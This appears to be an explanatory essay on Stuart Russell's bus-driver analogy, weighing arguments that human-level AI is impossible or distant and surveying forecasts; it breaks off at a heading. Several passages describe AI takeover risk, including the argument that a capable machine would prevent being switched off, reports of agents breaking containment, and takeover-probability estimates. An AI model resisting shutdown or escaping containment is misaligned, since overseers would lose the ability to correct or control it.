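# Stuart Russell's bus-driver analogy and the claim that human-level AI will never arrive

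## What Russell said, whom he was answering, and how the argument works

The bus-driver analogy is Stuart Russell's reply to AI researchers who say that human-level AI will never arrive. Human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that matches people across the whole range of mental tasks. Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, asks readers to picture a bus carrying all of humanity. The driver admits that the bus is heading for a cliff but asks the passengers for their trust, because "we'll run out of gas before we get there". The driver stands for the researchers, the driving for their work, and running out of gas for their failing to reach its goal.

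Russell is criticising his own profession. He founded and directs Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and he wrote the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, first published in 1995, with Peter Norvig. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) recalls that the textbook's last section, "What If We Do Succeed?", reached no firm conclusion, but by 2013 he had become convinced that the question was possibly the most important one facing humanity.

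The cliff stands for the loss of human control over superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in practically every field (Russell also calls it superhuman AI). Russell traces the danger to what he calls the standard model, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine looks for the actions most likely to achieve it. Control engineers follow this model when they design an autopilot to minimise a cost function, and statisticians follow it when they minimise prediction error. But nobody can write down completely and correctly what people want. When the machine is weak, a wrong objective does limited harm. Russell's example is the social-media algorithm that maximises clicks, which he thinks it does partly by making its users more extreme and so more predictable. A machine much more capable than people would pursue a wrong objective much more effectively.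 It would also have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, even without malice or a survival instinct, because it could not achieve its objective while off.

### The versions of the analogy

Russell's essay *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* seems to contain the oldest printed version of the analogy. He treats a September 2016 report as recent and cites papers dated 2017, so he probably wrote the essay in late 2016 or early 2017. In it he goes through objections that AI researchers had raised, in print and on conference panels, to worries about superintelligence. The first is "Human-level AI is impossible", and the bus analogy is part of his answer. In this version, the driver says simply that he is "driving toward a cliff".

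In *Human Compatible*, the bus driver describes going "as hard as I can towards a cliff". The passage comes in the first chapter, just after the story of Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who dismissed atomic power. Russell is answering what he calls a kind of denialism inside the AI community, which extends to denying that the field can ever reach its long-term goals. He adds that success is not certain, and is "quite unlikely" in the next few years, but that it would be prudent to prepare.

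Russell (2019) used the bus analogy again in a *New York Times* op-ed that October, in a different context and with "as fast as I can" in place of "as hard as I can". He argues that if nobody replaces the standard model in time, humanity may have to choose between curtailing AI research, which would mean losing its enormous benefits, and risking control of its own future. Some sceptics believe they have a "third option", which is to carry on as usual because superintelligent machines will never arrive. Russell compares that option to the bus driver and closes by saying "I'd rather not take the risk."

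The added speed makes the driver look worse. In the early essay he might be coasting, but in the book he has his foot on the accelerator while he counts on the engine to stop. That is closer to Russell's actual complaint that researchers are putting all their effort into something they tell the public can't be done.

In the essay, Russell argues against the claim that human-level AI is impossible, and in the op-ed he argues against the slightly different claim that superintelligence will never come. Someone might accept that machines could match people and still doubt that they will far surpass them. Russell treats the two claims as one, and for most purposes both can be called the impossibility claim.

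Spoken versions are harder to find. In an NZ Herald interview from around the time of the book, Russell said that "the bus is going fast, and no one has any plans to stop". When asked where it was going, he answered, "Off the cliff." This version has no driver making promises and no mention of gas, so it is a complaint that AI development is drifting and doesn't address the impossibility claim.

### The sentence about superhuman robots

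Russell had in mind "Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030", which the first panel of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) published in September 2016. The computer scientist Eric Horvitz proposed AI100, and Stanford University accepted it in 2014. Every five years it recruits a panel of experts to assess the state of the field. The 2016 report had seventeen authors, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks and Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI.

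The sentence that provoked Russell is in the opening paragraph of AI100's *Overview* of that report. The panel calls the frightening portrayals of AI in films and novels fictional and says that real AI is already improving health, safety and productivity. Unlike in the movies, it sees "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon", and it adds "or probably even possible". The rest of the overview covers self-driving cars, tutoring software, policing and jobs in a typical North American city within fifteen years.

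In the book, Russell treats this as the first time serious AI researchers had publicly claimed that human-level or superhuman AI was impossible. That is only partly fair. The panel wrote "probably", which he omits from his paraphrase. It was discussing a race of robots like those in films, and a person can think such a race impossible while expecting a computer program that reasons as well as a human. Denying that superhuman machines are possible also doesn't rule out human-level ones. Somewhat awkwardly, Russell in his own essay cites a 2016 piece by Etzioni, one of the seventeen, to support the statement that most experts expect human-level AI within the century.

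Still, the panel did not need those last four words, because "on the horizon" already covered the fifteen years it was studying. "Even possible" has no time limit, and a reader who saw it in a report by leading researchers would reasonably conclude that superhuman machines were not worth thinking about. Russell is also right that the panel gives no support for the claim. The closest the overview comes to a reason is its remarks that each application currently takes years of specialised work and that reliable mechanical parts are expensive. Those are reasons to expect slow progress in household robots, but they have no bearing on what is possible in principle. So the panel did claim impossibility, though the claim was hedged, rather offhand and about robots, and Russell restated it in a stronger form.

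Russell also compares the panel to a group of leading cancer biologists who announce that they have been fooling everybody and always knew there would never be a cure. The bus analogy makes the AI researchers look reckless, while this one makes them look inconsistent, because they disown the purpose of their own field. Its force depends on whether human-level AI really is that purpose. Russell says it always has been, and he can point to the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where AI got its name, which conjectured that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. But many AI researchers have spent their careers on problems such as speech recognition or route planning and never promised human-level AI.

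Russell suspects that experts have two motives for saying human-level AI will never arrive. One is to be rid of the "gorilla problem", the worry that humans will depend on smarter machines as gorillas now depend on humans. The other is tribalism, the urge to "circle the wagons" when outsiders seem to be attacking AI. *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, a magazine version of the chapter, keeps the biologists, leaves out the bus and gives tribalism as "the main reason". Russell finds it odd to defend AI by saying that it will never succeed. He may be right about these motives, but he is guessing, and they have no bearing on whether the panel was right. Elsewhere in the same chapter, he correctly objects when his opponents attack the people who warn about AI.

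AI100's third report came out on 10 November 2026. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists its twelve main takeaways, none of which repeats the 2016 claim or mentions superhuman AI. One takeaway is that AI risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging". Another is that few people predicted, even five years ago, where AI would be today. The first panel had found no "general purpose" AI. Michael Wooldridge, the Oxford professor who chaired the new panel, said that such tools had gone "from being a point of speculation to an everyday reality", as Constantin (2026) reports in *Stanford AI100 report*. Norvig, Russell's co-author, was on the new panel. The panel's members think the method behind recent advances, adding ever more data and computing power, is running short of new high-quality data and has become very expensive. They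 expect progress to continue through better algorithms, smaller models and more time for the models to reason.

### The steps of the argument

Without the bus, the argument goes like this:

1. AI researchers are trying to build human-level AI and then to go beyond it.
2. If they succeed before anyone knows how to keep such machines under control, the result will be disastrous.
3. The only reassurance that the sceptics offer is that the attempt will fail.
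4. They give no evidence that it will fail.
5. So the reassurance is not enough, and people should prepare for success.

Russell needs to show only that nobody has ruled out human-level AI, not that it is coming. He can therefore call success in the next few years unlikely and still want the work on control to start. His conclusion is also modest. In the early essay, he writes that no one is arguing for curtailing AI research, and he asks for attention to the harm that badly designed systems could do.

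A researcher could object that the analogy doesn't apply to their work. Building a better tumour detector, for example, does not obviously bring superintelligence closer. This was a reasonable objection in 2016, when nearly all AI systems were specialised, but it is harder to defend now that millions of people use general-purpose systems. The claim that success would be disastrous depends on the account of the standard model above, and many people dispute it.

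The claim about the sceptics' only reassurance is true of the imaginary driver but not of sceptics in general. Russell's own writings include many other reassurances he has heard, such as that we can switch the machines off, that humans and AI will work in teams, and that a machine without emotions will not want power. He thinks all of them fail, but the analogy by itself doesn't answer a researcher who relies on one of them. The charge of missing evidence fits the 2016 report, but it applies less well to the philosophers and mathematicians who have argued for impossibility at length, and whom Alan Turing was already answering in 1950.

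### Does the sceptic concede the danger?

Russell also writes in the essay that the impossibility claim "appears to concede" that superintelligent AI would be a significant risk if it were possible. The analogy includes the same concession, since the driver's speech begins with "Yes".

A sceptic who denies that superintelligence is possible has not conceded that it would be dangerous, just as someone who says there are no ghosts has not admitted that ghosts would be dangerous. The sceptic can consistently hold that superintelligence is impossible and that it would be harmless if it did exist. At least one of the 2016 report's seventeen authors, Brooks, did dispute the danger. He has argued that a program clever enough to subvert human society would have to understand the trouble it was causing. Russell quotes this argument in the magazine article and rejects it.

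Russell may have been thinking of how people normally talk. If passengers ask a driver about the cliff and he answers only by telling them how much fuel is left, they will suspect that he has nothing better to tell them. That suspicion is sensible, and "appears" is a fair word for it. But it is a reason to ask the sceptic a second question, and the sceptic may have an answer. The passages on impossibility in *Human Compatible* do not repeat the remark.

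### How sure the driver has to be

Suppose the driver does grant the danger and relies on the fuel alone. How confident must he be before the passengers can relax? The risk they face is the chance that the bus reaches the cliff multiplied by the chance of disaster if it does:

risk = (1 − confidence that the attempt will fail) × (chance of disaster if it succeeds)

These numbers are illustrative, not anyone's estimates. Suppose the driver is 95% sure that AI research will fail, and that success would bring disaster one time in ten. The risk of disaster is then 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 1 in 200. If the disaster killed all eight billion passengers, the expected death toll would be 40 million. To bring the risk down to one in a million, the chance of success would have to be 0.000001 ÷ 0.10 = 0.00001, so the driver would have to be 99.999% sure that the research will fail.

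| Confidence that the attempt will fail | Risk, if success brings disaster one time in ten |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 20 |
| 95% | 1 in 200 |
| 99% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 99.999% | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Being 99.999% sure means expecting to be wrong once in 100,000 predictions of the same kind. People are rarely that confident about the future of a technology, and the 2016 panel did not claim to be. The panel wrote "probably", which makes the sentence easier to defend as a statement about robots but much less useful as a reason not to worry.

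The calculation also shows why the supposed concession matters. A sceptic who doubts both that superintelligence will arrive and that it would be dangerous can multiply two small probabilities. If he is 99.9% sure that it will never arrive, and 99.9% sure that it would do no harm if it did, he puts the risk at one in a million. Both are very strong opinions, but neither is as strong as the one the driver needs when he relies only on running out of fuel.

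The one-in-ten figure depends on the danger being serious, and anyone who thinks it is minor will use a much smaller number. The calculation also leaves out the benefits of continuing AI research. Russell himself expects a golden age if all goes well, and in the op-ed he counts the lost benefits as a real drawback of curtailing research. One in a million is a strict limit on risk when the potential benefits are that large; patients accept far worse odds from surgery they expect to help them.

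## Arguments and precedents on whether human-level AI is impossible

A proof that human-level AI is impossible would justify the bus driver's promise. Philosophers and mathematicians have offered such proofs for more than seventy years. In *Human Compatible*, Russell gives them a short paragraph and names most of their proponents only in the endnotes. He writes that he has "never heard a serious argument" that some level of machine intelligence lies beyond human ingenuity. Two arguments of roughly that kind have appeared since, one from a philosopher and an AI entrepreneur and the other from a group led by a cognitive scientist.

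### Turing's replies and Gödel's theorem

Alan Turing spent much of his 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" answering people who thought that machines could never think. Some said that thinking needs an immortal soul, and Turing replied that God could presumably give one to a machine. Others listed things that no machine would ever do, such as fall in love or enjoy strawberries and cream. Turing thought they were judging by the crude machines they had seen. Another objection, which goes back to Ada Lovelace in 1843, was that a machine can only do what people order it to do. Turing answered that machines often surprised him and that a machine might learn.

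Another objection was that a machine could write a sonnet without feeling anything. Turing answered that nobody can directly check what other people feel either. The philosopher John Searle later raised a related objection in his Chinese room argument. A person who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book does not understand Chinese, he argued, so neither does a computer that follows a program. In 2014 Searle was still using the argument against fears of superintelligence. Even if it were correct, it would not support the bus driver's claim, because a machine could outwit people without understanding anything.

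The most technical of the old objections starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. For any consistent set of axioms and rules that covers basic arithmetic and that a computer could apply, Gödel showed how to write a true statement that the rules cannot prove. The Oxford philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that this sets people apart from machines. If a mathematician's reasoning were just a computer program, he argued, that program would have a Gödel statement it could not prove. But the mathematician can see that the statement is true, so the mathematician is not that program. The physicist Roger Penrose extended the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* and *Shadows of the Mind*.

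The standard reply is that the mathematician cannot see that the statement is true. Gödel's method shows only that it is true if the program is consistent, and the program can prove that much itself. To know that the statement is true, the mathematician has to know that the program is consistent, and nobody could know that about a program as complicated as a brain. According to *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020), Penrose's broad argument assumes that the procedures mathematicians use "ought all to be knowable". That is doubtful for people, and also for modern AI, since engineers train neural networks without knowing in detail what procedures the networks end up with.

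Turing answered more simply that the argument needs a machine that never makes errors, and "this is not a requirement for intelligence" (quoted in *Beyond Turing Machines*, 2009). People make errors too. *Non-computability of human intelligence* (2018) tries to make the case without Gödel's theorem, but it concludes only that some person cannot be both computable and, in a specific sense, sound. Since even mathematicians make mistakes in their proofs, it may be reasonable to give up soundness.

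Even if Lucas and Penrose are right that no digital computer can recognise every mathematical truth that people can, a computer might still surpass people at engineering or war. Their argument also covers only computers. Penrose believes the brain relies on a physical process that no computer can carry out, and engineers who understood that process might build it into another kind of machine.

### Minds as complex systems

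Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), make a much more ambitious case. Landgrebe founded a German AI company, and Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. Slightly simplified, they argue as follows:

1. Human-level AI requires technology at least as intelligent as people.
2. The only way to build it is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
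3. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system are a complex system.
6. So human-level AI is impossible.

They use "complex system" to mean, roughly, one that keeps evolving and never settles into equilibrium, so its behaviour depends on its context and its past. They accept that the brain is entirely physical, but they think machines will never match even a crow.

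Landgrebe and Smith's *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) restates the argument in terms of ergodicity. In an ergodic process, what happens to one case over a long time matches the average over all cases. The paper's counterexample comes from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal chances. Average wealth across many players grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 1.05. But a player who wins and loses equally often loses 10% every two rounds, because 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, which is about 5% a round. Nearly every player therefore goes broke eventually, even though average wealth keeps growing.

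Machine learning also relies on averages. Training adjusts a program to reduce its average error on n past examples:

average error = (error on example 1 + … + error on example n) ÷ n

A low average error on past examples guarantees a low error on new cases only if they come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith say that human life keeps producing cases from outside that distribution, so good results in training don't guarantee good results later.

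Landgrebe and Smith are right that there is no guarantee, but that does not show that human-level AI is impossible. Nor are non-ergodic processes always hard to model, since the calculation about the gamblers models one accurately. Landgrebe and Smith reply that this example is too simple to tell us about real complex systems. Their argument then depends entirely on the messiness of real systems, which human brains can handle. They themselves say that the brain responds adequately to such processes "without any preparation". Their restatement does not explain how a physical organ does this or why no machine could.

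William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, replies in detail in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). He argues that Landgrebe and Smith show only that nobody currently knows how to model complex systems fully, and then conclude that nobody ever could. Turing, by contrast, proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide for every program whether it will eventually stop. He did so by deriving a contradiction from the assumption that one could. Landgrebe and Smith derive no contradiction. They say that the necessary mathematics would take a bigger breakthrough than calculus, and that Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought it would never come. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority.

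He also objects that an AI only has to do the job about as well as people do, without copying the brain in detail, and people get by on partial and often mistaken models of the world. Engineers build many things they cannot model completely, including steam engines, which Landgrebe and Smith themselves use as an example of a complex system. This objection is the more damaging one because it would hold even if the mathematics never improved.

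The 2022 book also claimed that nobody could even begin to collect the data for training a neural network to respond appropriately throughout any given conversation. Readers could check this claim a few months later, when ChatGPT appeared. Like people, ChatGPT does not always reply appropriately.

Landgrebe and Smith now answer that AI systems score well on tests partly because the test questions have leaked into their training data. Such leaks have certainly happened, though Landgrebe and Smith concede that bad tests do not prove their thesis. But one of their examples involves flaws that make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI audited 138 programming problems that a strong model did not consistently solve, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions.

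If Landgrebe and Smith were right, the driver would be right too. Their argument covers all software, whether people write it by hand, train it on data or copy it from a brain.

### A proof about learning from data

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest, Adolfi and colleagues claim to have proved that creating human-like AI is "intrinsically computationally intractable", which means that the computing time needed grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could finish. They accept that thinking may be a form of computation, so they do not say that human-like AI is impossible in theory. The Dutch-language trade magazine Computable, however, quotes Iris van Rooij, a professor of computational cognitive science at Radboud University in the Netherlands, as calling human-level AI "impossible".

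The proof imagines an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions and can sample freely from a record of situations and how people behaved in them. Dr Ingenia has to find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that behaves suitably a little more often than guessing would:

chance of suitable behaviour ≥ chance by guessing + ε(n)

Here n is the size of the situation's description. The margin ε(n) can shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. This is a very low bar for human-level intelligence, so it would be striking if no efficient method could clear it.

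Van Rooij and colleagues use a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance to argue that Dr Ingenia cannot have an efficient learning method. The puzzle supplies strings of zeros and ones, each with a label. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and the task is to say which. If Dr Ingenia had an efficient learning method, anyone could solve the puzzle by running it on the strings and checking whether it found a program that beats guessing. But the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that the puzzle belongs to a class of problems for which experts believe no efficient method exists. If they are right, Dr Ingenia's method cannot exist either.

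Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the proof uses the same letter, D, for both human behaviour, which follows particular patterns, and the strings in the puzzle, which can follow any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently. A method that learns human behaviour might therefore fail on the puzzle's strings, and then there would be no contradiction.

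Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, adds that the proof would also work if "recognising the photographs in ImageNet" replaced human behaviour. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled pictures, which a neural network learned to classify in 2012. The proof would even show that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from light ones.

One might try to repair the argument by saying that people can carry out any algorithm, including encryption, so some human behaviour really is unlearnable. Guerzhoy answers that people have little working memory and run such algorithms with pen and paper, and that a record of the intermediate steps could make the behaviour much easier to learn. If the record leaves out a secret key, no machine can predict the coded message, but no person could either, and nobody would call a person unintelligent for failing to.

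His reply rebuts the proof without claiming to show that human behaviour is learnable. That leaves the question open, so the driver can't rely on the proof. Even a repaired proof would rule out only one route, learning from examples of human behaviour. Engineers could still write programs by hand, try to copy the brain, or train systems by trial and error. A machine also doesn't have to be human-like to be dangerous, just as a chess program can beat a grandmaster without being able to predict the grandmaster's moves.

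### What the brain shows

Russell responds to the impossibility claim by asking what evidence there could be "that no physically possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain."

Russell means that there could be no evidence that human-level AI is impossible, which goes too far. Physicists have excellent evidence that no arrangement of atoms makes a perpetual motion machine, because such a machine would break the laws of thermodynamics. Landgrebe and Smith compare their thesis that human-level AI is impossible to the impossibility of perpetual motion. But nobody has found a law of nature that a machine cleverer than people would break, so Russell is right that no such evidence exists now.

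The brain is good evidence against some impossibility claims. It is a physical object that weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on roughly 20 watts, so matter can have human-level intelligence, unless the mind is not physical. Evolution also produced the brain without a mathematical model, which weakens the claim that a builder must have one.

The existence of human brains does not prove that a digital computer can do what a brain does, and Penrose doubts that it can. Nor does it prove that people are clever enough to build such a machine, or that they could do it in a reasonable time. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the brain. The physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985 that a universal computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Landgrebe and Smith fairly point out that even if he is right, a perfect simulation of a brain would have to start from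 the state of about 10²⁶ particles, which nobody can measure. A useful simulation might need far less detail, though, just as weather forecasts work without tracking molecules.

The brain's existence also doesn't prove that anything better than a brain is possible, but the indirect case for that seems strong. Brains have to fit inside skulls, and nerve signals travel at about 100 metres a second at best, far slower than signals in a wire. A machine that only matched a good engineer but ran a hundred times faster would outperform every engineer alive.

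### Rutherford, Szilard and the predictions that held

Russell's favourite precedent comes from nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in the next morning's *Times*, went for a walk in London and thought of the neutron-induced chain reaction. Russell writes that the problem went "from impossible to essentially solved in less than twenty-four hours".

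The story is broadly true, but "essentially solved" is an exaggeration. Szilard had realised that if some element gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed, a large enough lump of it could sustain a chain reaction, but he did not know of any such element. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered the splitting of uranium only at the end of 1938, and the first reactor ran in Chicago in December 1942, nine years after the walk. Accounts of exactly when Szilard had the idea also rely on his later recollections.

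Rutherford was less foolish than the story suggests. According to the *Times*, he was talking about breaking up nuclei by firing particles at them. He was right about that method, which used far more energy than it released. His mistake was to conclude that every method would fail because the ones he knew did. Rapaport accuses Landgrebe and Smith of the same mistake.

Still, this is one case, and Russell chose it because the expert was wrong. People rarely retell predictions of impossibility that held. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine perpetual motion machines, or attempts to square the circle, double the cube or trisect an angle by the classical methods. It was right about all four, although mathematicians did not prove the three geometrical constructions impossible until the nineteenth century. Someone who selected only cases like these could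 make it seem unwise to bet on human ingenuity.

Rutherford's mistake shows that a leading expert can be confidently wrong about his own field, which matters to a driver who needs to be 99.999% sure. But it is weak evidence about whether human-level AI is possible, because nobody has a fair sample of impossibility claims for estimating how often they fail.

### Who still says it is impossible

In his July talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell (2024) said of AI that exceeds human abilities that "almost no one thinks that this is impossible". He cited no survey, and he was speaking at a meeting on AI safety, where few people would think it impossible. In the same talk, he agreed with the AI researcher Yann LeCun that large language models may be a detour, and said that making them bigger is not the answer. He reported that Peter Norvig thinks the basic template for human-level AI already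 exists. They disagree about which methods will lead to human-level AI, but none of these views is an argument that it can never be reached.

The impossibility claim still has defenders outside that circle, mostly philosophers. The second edition of Landgrebe and Smith's book (2025) keeps the core argument unchanged. In an endorsement of the book, the philosopher Robert Hanna says that AI cannot "even in principle" be intelligent as people are. In October 2026 Landgrebe and Smith repeated that no machine will ever reach human-level intelligence.

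Other sceptics say that the question is badly put. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that general intelligence has no meaning apart from a particular range of tasks and a particular budget of resources, so nobody can say without qualification that a machine has it. The paper does not argue against progress in AI. Russell had already answered a similar argument from Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, who wrote that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replied that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than people, yet they survive only because people let them.

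Of all these sceptics, Landgrebe is the closest to Russell's bus driver. Landgrebe runs an AI company, and the book tells readers worried about machines taking over to "Relax." But Russell was complaining about people who are trying to build human-level AI. Landgrebe is not trying to do that, and the company's software handles tasks such as insurance claims and medical billing.

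## Forecasts and measured progress on how far off it is

A driver who can't promise that the fuel will run out might still say that the cliff is many miles away. This is the too-soon claim, that human-level AI is possible but too distant to worry about yet. In its best-known version, Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who has led AI work at Google and Baidu, compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about "overpopulation on the planet Mars".

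### The asteroid and the trip to Mars

Russell responds with an analogy to an asteroid. If astronomers found that a large one would hit the Earth in 2069, governments would start working on a solution at once rather than wait until 2068, because they could not know in advance how long it would take. A danger fifty years away can therefore require work now, and Russell's concern about superintelligence has never depended on its being close.

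Russell also thinks Ng's comparison is false. It sounds convincing partly because nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments are already putting enormous resources into more capable AI. Russell's corrected comparison is to a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people will breathe, drink or eat there.

The two Mars stories differ in another way, which Russell doesn't mention. Overpopulation would build up over generations after the first landing, so the settlers would see it coming and could respond. A lack of air would kill the first settlers within minutes. Ng's version fits better if the dangers of human-level AI would grow slowly after it arrives, and Russell's fits better if people would have little time to react. People who follow AI closely still disagree about this.

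### How early the work has to start

The asteroid reply amounts to a rule:

latest safe starting date = arrival date − preparation time

Preparation time is how long it would take to find and put in place a way of keeping very capable AI under human control. Since nobody knows the arrival date, the rule is more useful in terms of probability:

chance of arriving unprepared = chance that the AI arrives before (starting date + preparation time)

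In his 2019 op-ed, Russell wrote that a solution could take a decade. Suppose, for illustration, that human-level AI has a 25% chance of arriving by 2036 and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. If the work starts in 2026 and takes ten years, there is a 25% chance that human-level AI arrives before the work is finished. Someone who follows the first formula, taking 2050 as the best guess and subtracting ten years, would start in 2040 and face a 50% chance.

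Ten years may be optimistic. In his 2024 talk, Russell said he had been thinking for "the last decade and a bit" about how to give machines a problem whose solution is guaranteed to please people, however well the machines solve it. He reported progress, including a system that works out what a Minecraft player is trying to build and helps. But he said products to replace ChatGPT were "still some distance away".

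A sceptic can reply that work done too early may be wasted, because nobody yet knows what the dangerous systems will look like. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, but nobody in 1990 could have tested a safety method on a large language model, and methods for controlling the hand-written rule systems of the time would be of little use to engineers now. This is a good reason not to do all the work early, but the work will still take just as long. Suppose that four of the ten years of work have to wait until researchers can study something close to the final system. At that point they will be four years from being ready if they have already done the other six years' work, but ten years away if they have put everything off.

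Sceptics have also said that there would be plenty of warning. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago many computer scientists said they would panic when AI agents broke out of containment, or when AI solved the Clay Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics. Aaronson, a computer scientist, says that these things have now happened and that some sceptics name a new sign each time. A warning sign is useful only if it comes early enough to leave time to prepare, and the people who chose these signs had no way of knowing that they would. The time between the sign and the danger could be short. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that in September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic warned that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves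 itself faster and faster.

### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with "superforecasters", who have strong records of predicting events. It ran the eighth wave of this survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as an AI system on sale to the public that meets two conditions:

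- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

The median expert on the panel gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. Assuming this does happen, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

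Those dates are conditional on AGI arriving this century, so they make it look somewhat closer than the experts think. Multiplying the probabilities by 80% roughly corrects for this, giving 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20 by 2039, 0.40 by 2050 and 0.60 by 2065. Ten years of preparation starting in 2029 would then leave about a one in five chance that AGI arrives before the preparation is finished. If that led to disaster one time in ten, the risk of disaster would be about 1 in 50.

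The definition doesn't quite match Russell's cliff. It excludes an AI that could do every job at ten times the cost of a person, although such an AI might already be dangerous. An AI could also meet the definition without being a superintelligence.

The survey also asked for a forecast that could be checked much sooner. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, measures the longest software tasks that AI can complete at least 80% of the time, based on how many hours they take a human expert. When the survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. So the record had risen by more than four-fifths of the expected amount in under three weeks.

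Several people made much more urgent forecasts that November. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, had thought earlier in the year that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, partly because AI has improved so quickly at mathematics and is already speeding up AI research. After three months inside Anthropic, METR concluded that the company was progressing twice as fast on well-defined tasks as a year earlier, and that its use of AI probably explained most of the increase.

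Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is less convinced that this will continue. The fastest forecasts assume that AI can keep improving itself with a fixed stock of computers and data, so that perhaps ten years of progress would take six months. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too weak to make it likely. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, while the other guest, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, expects superintelligence in 2027. But Erdil's forecast has also moved earlier, as a 2025 interview with Patel opened with the view that AGI would take another three decades.

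Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, told an audience in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He put the risk at roughly 50% if development continues as fast as possible, according to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026). A week later he gave Patel one-year figures in *Paul Christiano* (2026), stressing that he was speaking as a private citizen.

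| Who | What they are forecasting | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel (median) | AGI, as the panel defines it | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
| Superforecasters (median) | The same | 2047, if it comes before 2100 |
| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Erdil | An intelligence explosion that makes AI better than any human expert before 2029 | About 20% |
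| Kokotajlo | The same | Over 50% |
| Christiano | Superintelligence within a year, if nobody slows down | About 1 in 3 |
| Christiano | AI takeover within a year | About 10% |

These forecasts are about different events, so the dates are not directly comparable. Christiano's takeover figure depends on both when the AI arrives and whether people can control it.

A survey can show what informed people believe and how far they disagree, but it can't show that they are right. Nobody has a record of correctly predicting the arrival of human-level AI, and the mistakes so far go in both directions. The panel expected slower progress on software tasks than occurred, while in 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. Individual forecasts have another problem, because people with striking views get more attention. Patel and Christiano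 also confirm each other less than they seem to, because they rely on some of the same evidence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano also pointed to the recent results in mathematics and to METR's finding about Anthropic.

The forecasts are still a problem for the claim that it is too soon to prepare. A distant best guess is not enough to support that claim, which requires confidence that human-level AI will not arrive within the time preparation takes. The median expert is not that confident, and neither is Erdil, who is on the slower side of the November debate but puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about one in five.

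### What AI can do in late 2026

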